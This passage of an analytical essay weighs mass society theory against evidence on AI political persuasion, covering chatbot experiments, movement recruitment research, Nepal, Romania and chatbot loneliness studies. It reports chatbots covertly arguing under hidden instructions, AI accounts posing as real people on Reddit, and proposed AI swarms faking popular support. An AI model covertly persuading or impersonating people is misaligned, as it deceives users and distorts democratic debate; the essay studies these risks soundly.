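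Extraverts generally have more company than introverts, so this doesn't support the idea that lonely people are the easiest to persuade. It isn't good evidence against Kornhauser either, because an extravert may belong to no organisation. Participants rated their own opinion change, and agreeable people may be more willing to tell a researcher that a conversation influenced them. All participants discussed their assigned topic with a chatbot, so there was no comparison group. The researchers invited 2,545 people, but the sample included only the 814 who completed all four conversations.

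To test Kornhauser's claim directly, researchers would need to ask people about their group memberships before they talk to an AI, then compare how much the AI changes the views of those with many memberships and those with few. They would also need to ask whom people talk to about politics, since a member who never goes to meetings may have nobody to check a claim with. A loneliness scale could not replace these questions, because people can feel lonely even when they belong to groups.

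### Why three countries cannot stand in for civic density

In the election experiments, AI moved votes least in the United States, the country Tocqueville admired for its associations. American civic life may have protected voters, but this result alone doesn't show that it did.

In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers suggest a simpler explanation, that Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. One reviewer raised other possibilities, including political polarisation, the number of parties, and differences in the design of the experiments.

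Another of their experiments makes the civic explanation look especially weak. AI moved support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group of voters, which is at least as large as the effects in Canada and Poland. Massachusetts had the same civic associations for the drugs measure as for the presidential election, so their strength cannot explain a difference between the two results. How much people already knew about the question, or how firmly they had made up their minds, can apparently change the effect as much as the country they live in.

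Three countries would be too few in any case, because they differ in dozens of ways. The participants were also volunteers from online panels, who may belong to several associations even in a country with very few active ones. The experiment would then reveal little about the rest of that country's population. A useful comparison would ask people in many countries a question equally unfamiliar to all of them and record each participant's group ties.

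### Whether persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

Experiments like these ensure that a persuasive conversation takes place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the platform, 3,160 people entered the eight-week main experiment.

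Some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, whenever it could do so naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI.

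Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote among participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and covert persuasion by about 1, which could easily be chance.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had seen it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the platform, which brought the share to 60 per cent by the end of the study. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The share would probably have been lower in ordinary use.

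The covert messages also had little effect on the people who received them. Among participants who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but they did not change their minds more. The covert messages were passing remarks of a sentence or two, which contain far fewer facts than ten minutes of argument.

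A chatbot can shift opinion even when its aim is hidden. In an earlier trial on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The discussions moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. The problem with the basic income instructions was that they could not make people sit through an argument they had not asked for.

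Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would risk losing more customers. That risk protects users only if they can switch to another chatbot, which people in Torva, the imaginary totalitarian country, might not be able to do. A government that controlled every available chatbot could have them raise politics as often as it liked.

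The practical lesson is that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier research by one of its authors, Ben Tappin, which found that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than how persuasive the content is. The arithmetic is simple:

- average change in a group = share of the group reached × average change among those reached

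Suppose AI moves isolated people's opinions by 15 points when it reaches them, but reaches only 5 per cent of them. Suppose it also moves active members of associations by 6 points and reaches 20 per cent of them. The average change, counting those it doesn't reach, is 0.75 points among isolated people and 1.2 among members. Members' opinions move further overall even though isolated people are, as Kornhauser would expect, easier to persuade, in this case two and a half times as easy. AI would need to reach 8 per cent of isolated people to make the two averages equal.

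The invented figures of 5 and 20 per cent may be the wrong way round. Isolated people may spend more time with chatbots, and more of that time on politics. But there are reasons to expect the opposite. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably those most interested in it, whose views are usually the hardest to change. Such people are also more likely to belong to parties, unions and campaign groups. On the experimental platform, only about 0.7 per cent of conversations concerned the coming midterm elections.

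Velez and colleagues reached few of the voters they tried to recruit for the experiment, even though they offered payment. They emailed 4.97 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Of those who entered the main experiment, 83 per cent had voted in 2024, compared with 72 per cent of all registered voters in the three states. The researchers recorded 20 characteristics of each participant, including education, income and political interest, but not their memberships or whom they talked to. Their results therefore cannot show whether isolated users had more or fewer persuasive conversations than others.

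The political scientist John Zaller described a similar problem in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message has to reach people before they can accept it. People who follow politics closely hear many messages but know enough to reject the ones they dislike, while people who ignore politics would accept more but hear little. Those in between may therefore change their minds the most.

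If isolation works like inattention, the voters most at risk from AI would be those with a few weak ties and some interest in politics. A country like Marland, where most unions and parties have collapsed but people vote in primaries and sign petitions, would still be at risk. The theory would also be harder to test, because a study that compared only the most isolated people with the most active could find no difference and miss a large effect on the people in between.

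A small average effect can still do damage. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that one percentage point could decide a close election. On the rival view, even a few converts can matter if they include club secretaries. If people who are active in groups are also the ones who talk to chatbots about politics, AI will reach some of those secretaries without anyone having to look for them.

### What groups do with a private conversation

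Sociologists have argued since the 1940s about whether the media influence people directly or through other people. Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld gave the best-known answer in *Personal Influence* (1955), a study of women in Decatur, Illinois. They described a *two-step flow*, in which ideas pass from newspapers and radio to "opinion leaders", and from them to everyone else. An opinion leader might be an ordinary neighbour whom others ask about a candidate because she follows the news, while they ask someone else about films. Katz and Lazarsfeld were partly replying to the view that each member of a mass audience faces the media alone.

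Lance Bennett and Jarol Manheim argued in *The One-Step Flow of Communication* (2006) that this was changing in the United States because people had fewer group ties and campaigns had enough data to aim messages at individuals. A well-aimed message could already contain the social cues that an opinion leader used to add, such as what people similar to the recipient think, so the second step would matter less. This is close to Kornhauser's account of leaders and the public dealing with each other directly.

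A chatbot fits the one-step flow better than any advertisement could in 2006, because it can also answer questions that a voter would once have taken to a well-informed neighbour. But the experiments give little support to the idea that messages work because they are aimed at individuals. Personal information added little to persuasion in Britain, and chatbots in Poland were about as persuasive when researchers told them not to personalise their messages. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* tested eight instructions, and telling the chatbot to show that other people, especially similar people, held a view worked less well than telling it to supply facts. A chatbot may be able to persuade people without an opinion leader because it can inform them, even if it is not very good at replacing the influence of their friends.

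The experiments also don't show that AI would be more persuasive than an opinion leader. The canvassers and debaters were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and the researchers warn that AI's advantage over them may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. A long-serving shop steward, for example, may need fewer facts than a stranger would to persuade members of the union branch.

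If members do mention an AI conversation to their group, the group could correct what the AI said or spread it. Kornhauser's theory suggests more correction, and the rival view more spreading, at least where people have lost faith in their government. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so the group may not discount an argument because it came from a chatbot.

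To settle this, researchers need to compare the person who talked to the chatbot with similar people who have no group, and to measure members of her group who never talked to it. If they measured only her, they could mistake ordinary forgetting for correction by her friends, because her opinion will probably drift back anyway, as most participants' opinions did within ten months.

| What the group does | The member who talked to the chatbot | Fellow members who did not |
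|---|---|---|
| Corrects the claim | Drifts back faster than people with no group | Do not move towards the chatbot's view |
| Spreads the claim | Keeps the new opinion for longer | Move towards the chatbot's view |
| Never hears of it | Drifts back at the usual rate | Do not change |

Comparing members of the same union branch may not show whether they are correcting a chatbot's message or spreading it. Suppose a chatbot moves one member by 10 points, and she then talks to a colleague who has not used it. The difference between them will be 5 points whether he talks her halfway back or she moves him 5 points toward her new view. An experiment that compared only these two would find in both cases that the chatbot's effect had halved, so Kornhauser's theory would appear to be right even if the branch was spreading the message. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to compare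 the whole branch with branches where nobody had talked to the chatbot.

Members of the same branch might reject a false claim about their own industry, which they know well, but pass on one about immigrants, which none of them can check. How mixed the membership is may matter too, although clubs open to everyone also helped the Nazis recruit in Weimar Germany.

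## Whether movements still need organisations

The second voter, who belongs to no groups, may agree with everything the chatbot tells him and still skip a rally, as most people who agree with a cause do. Kornhauser's theory is about whether he goes, so it needs to explain what turns sympathy into action. Kornhauser expected people with the fewest ties to be the most likely to go, but sociologists who later studied how movements recruit came to think that people without ties usually don't take part.

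### Groups that mobilise their members

Joseph Gusfield made an early version of this objection in *Mass Society and Extremist Politics* (1962). He thought isolation produced apathy more often than extremism, and that extremist politics often came from organised groups that the political system shut out, or from classes whose way of life was disappearing. For example, a farmers' league that has lobbied a ministry for ten years without result has a treasurer and a list of addresses, so it can act on its grievance more easily than a lonely farmer can.

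Maurice Pinard, a Canadian sociologist, took the argument further in *Mass Society and Political Movements* (1968). He accepted that intermediate groups can restrain their members, but argued that mass society theorists had overlooked how these groups can also mobilise them. If a group's members are attached to the existing order and disapprove of a new movement, a member who joins it risks losing friends. If they share the movement's grievance, they encourage one another to join. Even a neutral group can help a movement, because its members talk to one another and so hear about it early.

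Pinard studied the Social Credit party in Quebec. It won less than 1 per cent of the province's vote in the federal election of 1958, then 26 per cent and 26 seats in 1962. A party would struggle to grow that fast if it had to win over every voter separately.

Anthony Oberschall described a still quicker method, *bloc recruitment*, in *Social Conflict and Social Movements* (1973). A movement wins over a whole existing group, along with its leaders, meeting place and funds, as the Nazis did with the Reichslandbund. Oberschall thought that people without organisations could riot or hold a brief local protest, but that sustained resistance needed an organisational base and continuous leadership.

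These ideas became part of *resource mobilisation theory*, which largely displaced mass society theory in the 1970s. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald explain in *Social Movements* that the older theories seemed a poor fit for the popular, plainly political movements of the 1960s. The new theorists assumed that there is nearly always enough discontent to start a movement, so they looked instead at whether discontented people had money, time and organisation.

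Mass society theory and resource mobilisation theory differ sharply, according to Morris and Herring's *Theory and Research in Social Movements* (1984). Mass society theorists thought that organisations restrained movements, and that recruits were so detached that they might as easily join a radical movement as a reactionary one. Resource mobilisation theorists see recruits as people with interests, who weigh what they might gain by taking part against what they might lose.

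One reason such people stay at home is the free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous. If the government reopens a mill, everyone in the town benefits, including those who never marched for it, and one more marcher would hardly have changed the decision. Olson's solution was to give participants a separate reward or penalise those who don't take part. A union branch can do this with almost no effort, because its members will notice who missed the march.

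But an organisation doesn't have to consist of active members. In *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, McCarthy and Zald (1973) argued that paid staff, foundations, government and mass promotion campaigns were taking over work members used to do. They found "more than a kernel of validity" in conservative complaints about outside agitators, since a community organiser does a similar job.

A campaign that runs chatbots would fit this professional model well, because it needs money and a few skilled staff, and its supporters may never meet. Resource mobilisation theory therefore gives a reason to expect that AI persuasion will need some organisation behind it, but a well-funded head office might be enough, without unions or churches.

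The theory also has gaps that matter here. In a 1977 restatement (reprinted in Khelaia's *Social Movements Theory and Post Socialist Movements*), the same two sociologists called it a partial theory based heavily on the American case. They mostly ignored right-wing organisations and did not explore how differences in mass communication affect movements.

### How recruits come in

Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, studied how people first came into contact with the movements they joined. They compared several movements, using published studies and their own fieldwork, and surveyed university students in Texas. In all but one of the movements, most recruits came in through someone they already knew. This was true of 82 per cent of a sample of more than 300 American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement.

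The exception was Hare Krishna, which relied mainly on approaching strangers in public places. Snow and colleagues linked this to how much the movement demanded of its members. Members who are expected to give up their outside ties soon have no friends or relatives left to invite.

The figure of 82 per cent does not settle whether ties make a difference, because it describes only people who joined. Some of those who stayed away may also have had friends in the movement. To test this, a study has to compare people who took part with similar people who did not.

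McAdam made such a comparison in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986). In 1964, the Freedom Summer project sent volunteers, mostly white students from northern colleges, to Mississippi to register black voters and teach in temporary schools. The work was dangerous, and members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers just as the project began. Twenty years later McAdam examined the applicants' forms, which he had found at the Martin Luther King Jr Center in Atlanta, according to the French journal Contretemps. They covered 720 people who went to Mississippi and 241 who applied but never went.

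All 961 had supported the cause strongly enough to apply, so sympathy probably explains little of the difference in what they did. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to others who were going. This is nearly the opposite of what mass society theory would predict, at least for a dangerous act.

Membership itself may not have led anyone to go to Mississippi, since committed people tend to join more organisations. When McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the question in *Specifying the Relationship Between Social Ties and Activism* (1993), they found that neither belonging to many organisations nor having a close friend among the volunteers was enough to predict who went. Those who went tended to identify strongly with a community and to have ties that reinforced that identity. A student whose church friends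 saw the trip as a Christian duty was therefore more likely to go than one who belonged to five clubs that took no position on it.

Movements may also be slow to attract the people with the most to complain about. In December 1961 several hundred people protested against segregated restaurants on the road between Baltimore and Wilmington. For *Processes of Recruitment in the Sit-In Movement*, Pinard, Kirk and Von Eschen (1969) collected questionnaires from 386 of them. About 89 per cent held professional or managerial jobs or were training for them, and only 4 per cent were manual workers. Yet the few lower-status demonstrators were the most active. About 73 per cent had been on three or more earlier demonstrations, compared with 44 per cent of high-status demonstrators.

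Pinard and colleagues concluded that people who have been badly off for a long time work hard for a movement after joining it, but join late because they are less likely to have come across the political beliefs that would turn their troubles into a demand. The study had no comparison group of people who did not take part, and it measured deprivation, not isolation. But if the explanation is right, a chatbot could help a young movement by explaining its ideas to people no activist has spoken to. Kornhauser's prediction would then be more plausible for AI than it was for the movements of the 1960s.

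*Bringing the Crowd Back In* describes how people were recruited into the civil rights movement through churches, black colleges and civic organisations, but also through relatives, friends and neighbours. Ad hoc groups carried out many of the sit-ins. Walgrave and Wouters (2014) report in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* that researchers now widely think mobilisation spreads mainly through personal networks.

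Personal networks differ from intermediate groups. A voter who belongs to no association may still go to a rally if a friend is going. Studies that count friendships as ties therefore cast doubt on the idea that recruits are friendless, but they do not show that a country with more associations is easier to mobilise.

### What survives of Kornhauser's claim

Kornhauser was probably wrong to expect new movements to recruit mainly people with the fewest social ties, but several parts of his argument are consistent with this research.

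Snow and colleagues concluded that recruitment depends largely on the recruit having a tie to somebody in the movement and lacking other ties that would pull him the opposite way. The tie to the movement may be an old friendship or one that forms during recruitment. The lack of opposing ties is very close to Kornhauser's idea of availability. *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* contrasts research on political movements, which emphasises dense networks, with research on religious conversion, which emphasises converts' lack of a substantial network. The most likely recruit may be someone who knows one person inside the movement and nobody outside it who would object.

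A chatbot might take the place of that one person inside the movement. If people can come to trust it as they would a friend there, the first condition becomes easy to meet, and whether anyone objects matters more. This would favour Kornhauser's theory. But a chatbot cannot go to a rally with someone as a friend can, and the recruitment studies predate chatbots, so they cannot show whether a relationship with one has the same effect.

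Pinard argues that a group may restrain or mobilise its members depending on its position, which suggests where Kornhauser's prediction should hold. In Pellam, the imaginary pluralist country, the union negotiating a retraining fund has good reason to keep its members away from an extremist rally. If three governments in a row fail to pay for the fund, the same union may hire coaches to take its members to the rally. This resembles Berman's argument about Weimar, but it depends on each group's own position as well as on the quality of government. A researcher could record that position before AI persuasion begins.

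How long a movement lasts also matters. The riots and brief protests that Oberschall describes are roughly the unstable behaviour that Kornhauser expected from unattached people. In a country such as Marland, where ministers have no organised supporters, even a crowd that lasts only a week can do a lot of damage.

Finally, most of this research is about how movements mobilise people, and much less is about what kind of movement results. Walder (2009) complains that the study of movements has narrowed to mobilisation and seems broad because researchers have added new explanations of it. Kornhauser wanted to know why some movements set out to destroy democracy. Churches helped to recruit for the civil rights movement and choirs helped to recruit for Hitler, so evidence that movements recruit through friends does not explain the difference.

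### Persuading people to sign

Researchers in these studies did not decide at random whom a recruiter would approach. Two experiments published in April 2026 did this with AI. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked to an AI model that tried to get them to sign without revealing its aim. The rest had a neutral conversation with AI about a topic such as recycling.

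Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Anyone who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. It also raised the share who directed charity money to the petition's sponsor, by 11.3 points in the first and 6.1 in the second. AI had a smaller effect on harder work. When people could raise money by clicking up to 100 times on a screen, AI added 2.3 clicks, and the result was no longer clear when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

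The AI's effect on people's opinions was a poor guide to its effect on their actions. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures.

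| Strategy in the second experiment | Extra people who signed (points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the AI free to choose | 23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Getting a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, so they do not show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. With only 15 combinations and then eight strategies, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The strategies also differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, which left little variation to explain. Still, the results do show that how far a chatbot moves opinion may be a poor guide to how well it mobilises people, which is a serious limitation of most of the evidence on AI persuasion.

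The most important finding for Kornhauser's theory is that AI got signatures mainly by prompting people who already agreed to act. This comes from an exploratory analysis, in which the effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who had supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on opinion were concentrated among those who had not. A further check suggested that this difference did not arise simply because supporters' opinions were already at the top of the scale.

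Nobody knows where that agreement came from. The researchers recorded participants' age, gender, education and income, but did not design the experiments to find out which organisations participants belonged to. A supporter of the petition against facial recognition might have heard the arguments at her union branch, or formed her opinion alone in front of the television. If most supporters got their views through associations, AI is turning sympathy that associations created into action, and a movement would have more to work with in a country with many associations. If most formed their views alone, AI is reaching sympathisers whom no organisation ever asked to act, and Kornhauser's isolated voters matter a great deal.

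The number of existing sympathisers can easily matter more than differences in how people respond. Suppose a movement has 3,000 sympathisers in one town and 1,000 in another of the same size, and a chatbot gets an extra 20 per cent of sympathisers in each town, but nobody else, to act. It adds 600 activists in the first town and 200 in the second. Isolated sympathisers in the second town would have to be three times as responsive to close the gap. But an active union may already have asked all its sympathetic members to act, in which case the chatbot would add fewer activists there than in this example.

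Signing also took only a minute or two and exposed nobody to danger or a neighbour's disapproval. The same is true of the gifts to Save the Children in the earlier donation study. Participants earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers doubt that such conversations would be easy to bring about outside a paid survey. A volunteer who went to Mississippi, by contrast, gave up a summer and risked being killed. This evidence is far too weak to show that seven minutes of conversation could produce that kind of commitment.

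Every petition also had an established organisation behind it, such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Liberty, the Woodland Trust or Save the Children. These organisations had worked out a demand, and they could write to the signatories afterwards to ask for more. The experiments show that AI can recruit for an existing organisation, but not whether it could recruit without one.

### Crowds without organisations

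Large protests formed with little formal organisation well before chatbots could help. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg called this *connective action* in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012). In ordinary collective action, an organisation gets its members to agree on a position and then coordinates what they do. In connective action, people take up a theme broad enough to fit their own experiences and share it through their own online networks. For example, a nurse could apply "We are the 99 per cent", the slogan of the Occupy protests of 2011, to her student debt, and a builder could apply it to his mortgage, without either of them joining an organisation.

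Bennett and Segerberg argued that this weakens the free-rider problem, because people enjoy expressing themselves and need no other reward for sharing. In some of the protests they studied, established organisations still provided websites and other tools from the background, while in others the crowd organised itself.

A chatbot could find a personal version of a movement's theme for everyone it talks to. But connective action depends on people passing the theme on to friends, so an AI campaign would also have to connect its users with other people, for instance by drafting a post for them to share or by introducing users who live near each other.

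Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who has observed many protests, explained in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) why fast-growing movements often achieve little. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and sound equipment, and in doing so learned to make decisions together and trust one another. The protesters who filled Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013 could get supplies and publicity within hours through their phones, so they skipped that stage. When they later had to negotiate or change tactics, they had no accepted way of deciding who could speak for them.

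Tufekci also thought that a big crowd had become a weaker signal. In 1963 a senator could look at 250,000 people and infer that somebody could bring them back or get them to vote. A senator today can infer much less from a crowd of the same size that formed in a week. If AI makes crowds even easier to assemble, experienced politicians may learn to wait for them to go home. Marland's ministers gave way within days, but they might have kept their jobs if they had waited until the spring.

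AI might supply some of what such movements lack. It could keep the membership list, remind people about meetings, write the minutes and summarise what 50,000 supporters want. In the petition experiments, the strategies that produced the most signatures were planning when and where to act and building up commitments, which a good local organiser does anyway.

It is harder to see how AI could supply authority and trust. When a movement splits over whether to accept a minister's offer, the losing side has to go along with the decision, which people do more readily for leaders they know. Someone also has to visit the member who lost her job for striking. If supporters deal only with the chatbot, whoever runs it controls the movement, which becomes a mass organisation in Kornhauser's sense, though a friendlier one. Experiments lasting a few minutes cannot show how long people would stay in such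 a movement.

### Nepal and Romania

Nepal shows how far a movement can get online. In the summer of 2025, young Nepalis shared pictures of politicians' children with luxury cars and handbags. On 4 September the government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. Thousands of people protested on 8 September, and police killed 19 of them. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day, while crowds set fire to parliament. Protesters then used Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, to debate who should lead an interim government. Users of a server with more than 100,000 members chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She took office on 12 September, after talks involving the president and the army.

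The movement had more organisation behind it than it appeared to. The non-profit Hami Nepal ran the server and had helped to call the protest. It had spent years on disaster relief, so it already had volunteers and a good reputation.

Nepal also has many intermediate groups, including women's groups, charities and more than 20,000 community forest groups through which villagers manage woodland. But some of the most politically active associations, such as the student unions, are tied to the parties that the protesters blamed. A supporter of Kornhauser could say that urban students had few independent groups to turn to, while a supporter of the rival view could point to the many associations, some divided along party lines, under a government that had lost people's confidence. Choosing between the two accounts would require knowing which groups, if any, the protesters belonged to.

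There is no good evidence that AI persuasion played a significant part in Nepal. People were already angry, and they mobilised one another. Despite the violence, the case also falls outside the definition of extremist mobilisation, because the protesters' main demands were an end to corruption and a new government that would hold elections. It is relevant to Oberschall's distinction because a loosely organised crowd could remove a prime minister in two days, but replacing him took an existing non-profit, a respected judge and the army.

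Romania looks more like Marland. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with no party, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending and had only a small share in most polls. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence reports that described payments to influencers and some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days later.

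Surveys regularly place Romania near the bottom of the European Union for association membership and volunteering, although most Romanians belong to the Orthodox Church. A candidate with no organisation won two million votes there, as Kornhauser's theory would predict for a country with open elections and few active groups.

The case is much weaker as evidence about AI. The court's ruling referred to the opaque use of artificial intelligence and other digital technologies, but the declassified reports mainly describe coordinated accounts, paid promotion and how TikTok recommended videos. They do not show chatbots persuading voters in conversation, or establish how many votes the campaign changed. The investigative site Snoop later reported that tax inspectors had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government and had its own candidate.

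The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, held in May 2025. George Simion, who led an established far-right party with members of parliament and local branches, took up his cause. Simion won 41 per cent in the first round and lost the second to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. This could support Kornhauser's theory, because many of Georgescu's voters were available to Simion. It also suggests that a party helped hold those voters together after Georgescu was barred. Neither result shows that unattached people would have sustained a movement between elections.

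### Invented supporters

A campaign without real local groups may try to fake them. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, warns about large sets of AI-run accounts that work towards a common goal. Older automated accounts were fairly easy to spot because they tended to repeat the same message. The accounts in a swarm would keep stable identities and memories, write in different styles and adjust to how people reply. They could spend months in an online group for parents or anglers, talking about schools or fishing, before they began to make a political opinion look popular there.

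Schroeder and colleagues describe a threat and propose defences, but they do not measure a swarm's effect on an election. Other work suggests that parts of their scenario are feasible. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments on Change My View, a Reddit debating forum. Some accounts claimed personal histories, such as work as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results. The episode shows that invented people can take part in a real discussion for months, but it provides no reliable estimate of how many minds they changed.

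In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Ye and colleagues simulated an influence campaign on an artificial social network. The AI agents coordinated more closely when they knew which other accounts were on their side, even without a human directing each step. Because the whole network was artificial, the study tested how the agents behave, not whether people would believe them.

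An older model of crowds shows why a few invented supporters could matter. Morris and Herring describe the sociologist Mark Granovetter's idea that each person has a threshold, the share of a group they must see join before they will join too. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, one person will march alone, a second will march if one other does, a third if two others do, and so on. All 100 end up marching. But if the second person's threshold is two instead of one, the first person marches alone, because nobody else will join a single marcher.

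In the second town, one convincing fake marcher would be enough to start the march. People would count two marchers, one real and one fake, which would bring out the two people whose threshold is two, and the rest would follow. The fake would mislead people about how many others were going without changing their opinion of the cause, so a study of persuasion would miss its effect.

Morris and Herring object that Granovetter's model assumes people have complete information. This is a fair criticism of the model as a description of ordinary crowds, and people's incomplete information is also why fakes could work. People deciding at home whether to join a rally can't see who will turn up, although they can count the crowd once they arrive. A fake crowd might therefore be more useful for petitions, donations and online campaigns, where nobody sees the other participants, than for a rally.

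Group ties should give some protection here, even if nobody knows the facts about the mill. The first voter can ask at her union branch who is really going on Saturday, while the second has only the names on his screen. But if her branch has moved most of its discussion online and admits people nobody has met, some of those who answer her may be fakes too.

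## Whether AI weakens associations and exposes elites

AI might change a country's groups, or how easily the public can press its leaders. The first voter's union branch, for example, can tell her who is really going to the rally only while enough members still come to its meetings. Kornhauser's prediction and the rival one both take a country's groups as they are and then add AI persuasion, so a ranking based on today's figures would go out of date if AI caused such changes. In Kornhauser's formula, raising availability in Pellam, the imaginary pluralist country, from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the predicted extremist mobilisation there, even if nobody sends any more messages.

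### Television in Italy

A medium can change civic life years before politicians use it to persuade. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), by Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, describes such a case. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels spread across Italy, showing entertainment and no news. Some towns could receive them several years before others, partly because hills blocked the signal, so the researchers could compare otherwise similar towns.

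Berlusconi first stood for office in 1994. His party did about one percentage point better in towns that had received his channels early, and the effect lasted for five elections. It came mainly from the heaviest viewers, who were either very young or elderly when the channels arrived. Those who grew up with the channels were less civically engaged as adults and did worse in tests of cognitive skills. The older viewers got used to the channels and kept watching when the programming later included news that favoured Berlusconi.

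The children are the more relevant group for Kornhauser's theory, because nobody had tried to persuade them of anything political. But their lower test scores may explain their votes just as well as their weaker civic engagement does, and an effect of one point is modest. The case mainly shows that such changes can be slow, so an experiment that followed AI users for eight weeks would miss any effect that took ten years to appear.

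### Chatbots and company

Most research on chatbots and social life is about whether they make people lonelier. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. There were 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). People generally found the conversations pleasant, but by the end, those asked to have them were lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

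Random assignment makes this good evidence that the conversations caused the change, but the change may be small. The plan for the experiment, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), projected that about 8,000 people would finish, enough to detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. Participants also reported their own moods and meals, and they knew whether they were supposed to be talking to a chatbot.

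When people describe a quarrel to a chatbot, it may agree with them and harden the grievance. A union member who has fallen out with her branch secretary might hear from a colleague that the secretary had a point. If she talks instead to a chatbot that only agrees with her, she may be less inclined to go to the next meeting.

Two smaller experiments gave less clear results. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. This doesn't contradict the French result, because with roughly 90 people in each group, a simple comparison at the end could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger.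 That is nearly seven times the smallest effect the French experiment could detect.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more human, and that people who saw it as more human reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. Their measure of impact counted both helpful and harmful changes, so this finding does not show that the chatbot drove anyone away from other people.

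The other experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or talked and what they talked about. An early version of the paper reported small differences in loneliness between these groups, but a revised version detected no significant effects. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and saw less of other people, even after adjusting for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so something that happened during the study, such as a close friend moving away, may have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one was worse than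 not using one.

Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while, but they might not give people a reason to go out and meet others. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?* describes experiments in which 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial with students in which only those who texted another student became less lonely. They were also the most likely to keep up the habit afterwards.

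### Lonely people who belong to groups

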